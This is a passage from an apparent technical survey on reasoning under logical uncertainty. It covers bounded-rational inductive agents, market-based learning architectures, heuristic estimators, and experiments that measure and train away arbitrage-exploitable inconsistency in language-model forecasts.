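Suppose that in each round some option is sure to pay at least a certain amount, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount. Then a BRIA's average reward eventually matches or exceeds the average of those amounts. Oesterheld and colleagues read this as protection against being drained of money, since declining to trade is usually one of the options. A similar theorem shows that when options have random payoffs, the agent learns to earn at least their mean. This includes computed payoffs that only look random to the agent, such as digits of π.

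The guarantee holds even when an option's value depends on the agent. In one of the paper's examples, the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 if it picks the second. An agent that knew its own choice in advance would always prefer the other option, so no logically omniscient agent can choose optimally in this case. But a BRIA gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first.

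Machine-learning researchers often use a different standard, regret, which is the gap between the reward the agent received and the reward the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem to show that low regret can be a bad goal.

| The agent is certain to take | It earns | The other option would have paid | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
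| Option 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A BRIA learns to take option 1. An agent that minimises regret takes option 2 and gets a third as much reward. It is hard to see why an agent should give up reward to improve a comparison with options it didn't take, though some decision theorists would call the BRIA's choice a mistake.

The results for games are weaker. Two BRIAs that play each other can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could secure alone. That includes mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where many other learning rules always end in defection. But the theorem only proves that such agents exist, so the criterion doesn't guarantee that two given BRIAs will cooperate.

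Levine's September 2026 survey for mathematicians presents logical induction in this same setting, in its chapter on logic and game theory. The chapter begins with programs that read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, which keeps an agent off a safe bridge in Troll Bridge, implies that two FairBots cooperate. But FairBot either finds a proof or it doesn't, so Levine turns to logical induction for degrees of confidence before a proof is found. Logical induction serves here in its original role, as an account of credence. An agent that puts a price of 0.8 on "the opponent cooperates" still needs a way to choose its action, whereas a BRIA learns what to do without any such price.

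### What a BRIA gives up

A BRIA estimates only the reward of the option it takes. It makes no estimate for the twin prime conjecture unless someone offers it a bet on the conjecture and eventually pays. A bet on an independent sentence never pays, so the agent can't learn from it, whereas a logical inductor's prices for independent sentences φ and ψ must still be consistent with a proof of "φ or ψ".

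It also loses the guarantee about equivalent descriptions. Suppose each round offers a sure 0.6 and a contract worth 0.7, written in one of two ways. The agent will eventually take the contract in all but a vanishing share of rounds if an efficient hypothesis can recognise both forms, but it may keep refusing the second form if recognising it takes a long proof. By contrast, a logical inductor's expectations for a suitable sequence of equal quantities converge even when the proofs are too long for anyone to find. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could restore this kind of coherence.

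The agent still explores, although no longer at random. In the dam example, suppose that safe operation earns a reward of 0.9 and a flood earns 0. A hypothesis that recommends opening the gates has to bid more than 0.9, and it loses the whole bid each time a flood follows. If a reliable hypothesis has enough wealth to bid 0.9 from the start, the total allowance over 10,000 rounds covers at most 17 floods. Exploring 1% of the time would cause about a hundred, but even one flood would be unacceptable to a town below the dam, and most of the 17 could come early.

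Finally, a BRIA is short-sighted by design. It maximises the reward of the present round and ignores what its choice does to later ones.

### Buying and selling the right to act

Older market systems had a way to address short-sightedness. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in their reinforcement learning (RL) paper *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, trace these systems to John Holland's 1985 "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid to post messages on a shared board. Jürgen Schmidhuber later let the rules set their own bids and stopped credit from being created from nothing. In 1999 Eric Baum enforced strict property rights in his Hayek machine.

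In the Hayek machine, the highest bidder buys the right to act and pays its bid to the previous owner. Suppose one program pays 0.3 for the right and opens a door, which earns no reward. A second program then pays the first 0.8 for the right, walks through the door, and collects a reward of 1. The first program makes 0.5 and the second makes 0.2. The first program would have lost its 0.3 in the BRIA auction, but here it profits because it left the world in a state that another program would pay to act in.

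Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a "deep" market because one good passes through a chain of owners. They also propose a "wide" market, which divides the state of the world into many goods, so that a program can trade in iron ore without valuing anything else. Finding prices that balance supply and demand for many goods is often intractable, and they assume a method for doing it. They also show that a deep market can reproduce the computation of a standard neural network, though it would learn by shifting wealth between programs instead of adjusting weights by calculus.

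The idea most relevant to utility is that these markets would allow Demski's "complete feedback", since trainers could add their own traders. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh admit that they have no formal result to support this. They also want a theorem like BRIA's coverage condition, to show that the market gives the best policy a fair chance. In practice, trying out long lists of programs is far less efficient than ordinary training, which computes the direction of improvement. Their most workable suggestion is a market whose traders are language models.

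### Estimates from arguments

BRIAs and market systems learn from what has paid off. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center instead asked how an estimate should follow from reasons. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. They compare it to a proof checker, but while a proof checker needs a complete proof before it returns a verdict, an estimator always gives a number and revises it with each new argument.

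*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120.

| Arguments supplied | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
| A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5 |
| Also a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90 |
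| Proofs for all twenty digits | 78 |

Harder cases need a default for quantities that might be related. The presumption of independence is to treat two quantities as unrelated until an argument connects them. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, and so infinitely many. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime, but one of those numbers is always even. An estimator should accept the first argument, and should abandon the second once it is given the fact about even numbers.

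The 2022 paper seeks six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If one of the arguments contains a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is at least 0.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

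The last two properties are informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "connects" precisely. In 2022 the three authors knew of no estimator with all six.

If the arguments include a proof that X = Y, the second and third properties make the estimates of X and Y equal. The estimates of X − Y and Y − X must both be at least 0, and by linearity one is minus the other, so both are 0. This equality is exact and immediate, whereas a logical inductor's expectations only approach each other. But it is guaranteed only once someone has supplied the proof. Until then, an estimator may give 2 · 2 a value other than 4. A logical inductor can bring two expectations together before anyone has a proof.

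An estimator cannot satisfy the attractive rule that a valid argument never makes an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which valid arguments to supply can therefore mislead the estimator.

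Simple formulas can also give wrong or impossible probabilities. In one small logic circuit, two of the gates share an input, so treating every gate as independent gives a 47% chance that the output is 1 instead of the correct 25%. A method that tracks such correlations often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. In the digit example, the estimator's estimate is 90.5 after the proof about √101. It should also expect its estimate after the proof about √102 to be 90.5. This mirrors the 2016 theorem on a market's expectations of its own later expectations. Christiano and colleagues also want the errors to be unrelated to the estimator's other estimates, since any such relation could be used to improve the estimates. But a program could cheat on the first rule by recognising questions about its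 own later estimates and answering them with its present one.

They therefore tried requiring the errors to average zero over a whole class of similar quantities and to be uncorrelated with some simple predictors, a test that doesn't refer to the estimator's own output. This test conflicts with respect for proofs. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products of its entries, so it is positive if every entry is. Yet the estimator that passed the test sometimes gave negative estimates for such matrices, and a natural estimator that avoided negative estimates didn't pass. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

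Both papers distinguish their aim from logical induction. A logical inductor gives weight to whatever has predicted well so far. It wouldn't automatically raise the price of the twin prime conjecture when given the argument about twin primes, though it could learn to rely on arguments of that type after many of them had succeeded. A heuristic estimator should respond to the argument itself. Such an estimator would suit a reasoner with one important decision and no track record, but nobody has yet built one that behaves as intended.

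### Arbitrage against language models

Garrabrant and colleagues left open, as a question for experiment, whether fast predictors could learn to respect logical patterns. Language models suit such experiments because they will give a probability for almost any sentence and answer each question separately. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions from prediction markets and news articles and used a model to write logically related versions. They then asked language models to forecast each version on its own. Their ten checks test whether the forecasts respect relations such as negation, rewording and implication.

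They measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee. When the trader moves the price of a claim, a market maker pays ln(new price ÷ old price) if the claim turns out true, and ln((1 − new price) ÷ (1 − old price)) if it turns out false. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 to a question and 0.40 to a rewording of it. The trader guarantees the most profit by moving both prices to 0.555.

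| Trade | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Move the first price from 0.70 to 0.555 | −0.2321 | +0.3943 |
| Move the second price from 0.40 to 0.555 | +0.3275 | −0.2989 |
| Total | +0.0954 | +0.0954 |

A forecaster fails a check if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.40 for the same event are just far enough apart to fail. The table gives the failure rates of o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI. It also gives the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error across all the models tested, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

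| Check | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation with error, market | Correlation with error, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P implies Q | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P, Q, and "P and Q" | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P, "Q given P", and "P and Q" | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

So the model gave noticeably different answers to the same question more than half the time. Stable answers to reworded questions were a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions, and consistency about conditional probabilities was a much better one.

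Paleka and colleagues then used the arbitrage to correct the forecasts. Their program collects a model's forecasts on related questions, finds the trader's best prices, and reports those instead. Repeating this made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the relations used in the correction, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other relations or its accuracy. One reason is that a forecaster can pass some checks without forecasting well. For example, a forecaster that assigns 50% to everything passes both the rewording check and the negation check.

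Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran a larger test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, and computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. A trader who buys a third of a share in each range and sells a third of a share in the combined range is certain to make 0.011.

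The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, but more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Adding questions that linked two stocks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar also note that coherence does not guarantee accuracy. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

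Training can reduce these gaps. *Consistency Checks* only adjusted a model's answers afterwards. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that rewarding models for correct forecasts, without training them for consistency, lowered their arbitrage losses on the same benchmark. Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies the 2016 idea most directly, training models against traders that can combine only a few related claims at a time.

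Dragonevskiy first shows why ordinary training isn't enough. Suppose a body of text has two authors with recognisably different styles, one who asserts φ and one who denies it. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give φ a probability of 0.8 when the question is in the first author's style and 0.2 when it is in the second's. Those probabilities correctly predict what each author would write. But the style of a question is no evidence about whether φ is true, and a trader can buy at 0.2 and sell at 0.8. More text or a bigger model doesn't remove the difference between the two probabilities.

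Training against the trader reduced the losses on negated claims about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model collapsed into uninformative answers, much like the forecaster that always gives 50%. Adding a term that rewards calibration (claims given 70% should be true about 70% of the time) prevented this without reducing accuracy. With 7 billion parameters, the largest size tried, the model became almost perfectly coherent but was also close to certain about most items. Dragonevskiy counts part of this coherence as a failure, since prices of 0 and 1 can be consistent without being justified, and the training did nothing to prevent factual errors.

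In all these experiments, arbitrage shows that some number is wrong without showing which one. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a model gives 0.40 to one event and 0.50 to another that implies it. Raising the first forecast, lowering the second, or moving both to 0.45 would be equally coherent. The paper proposes comparing the evidence and reasoning that the model gave for each forecast. That again raises the question of how much an argument should move an estimate, which heuristic estimators were meant to answer.
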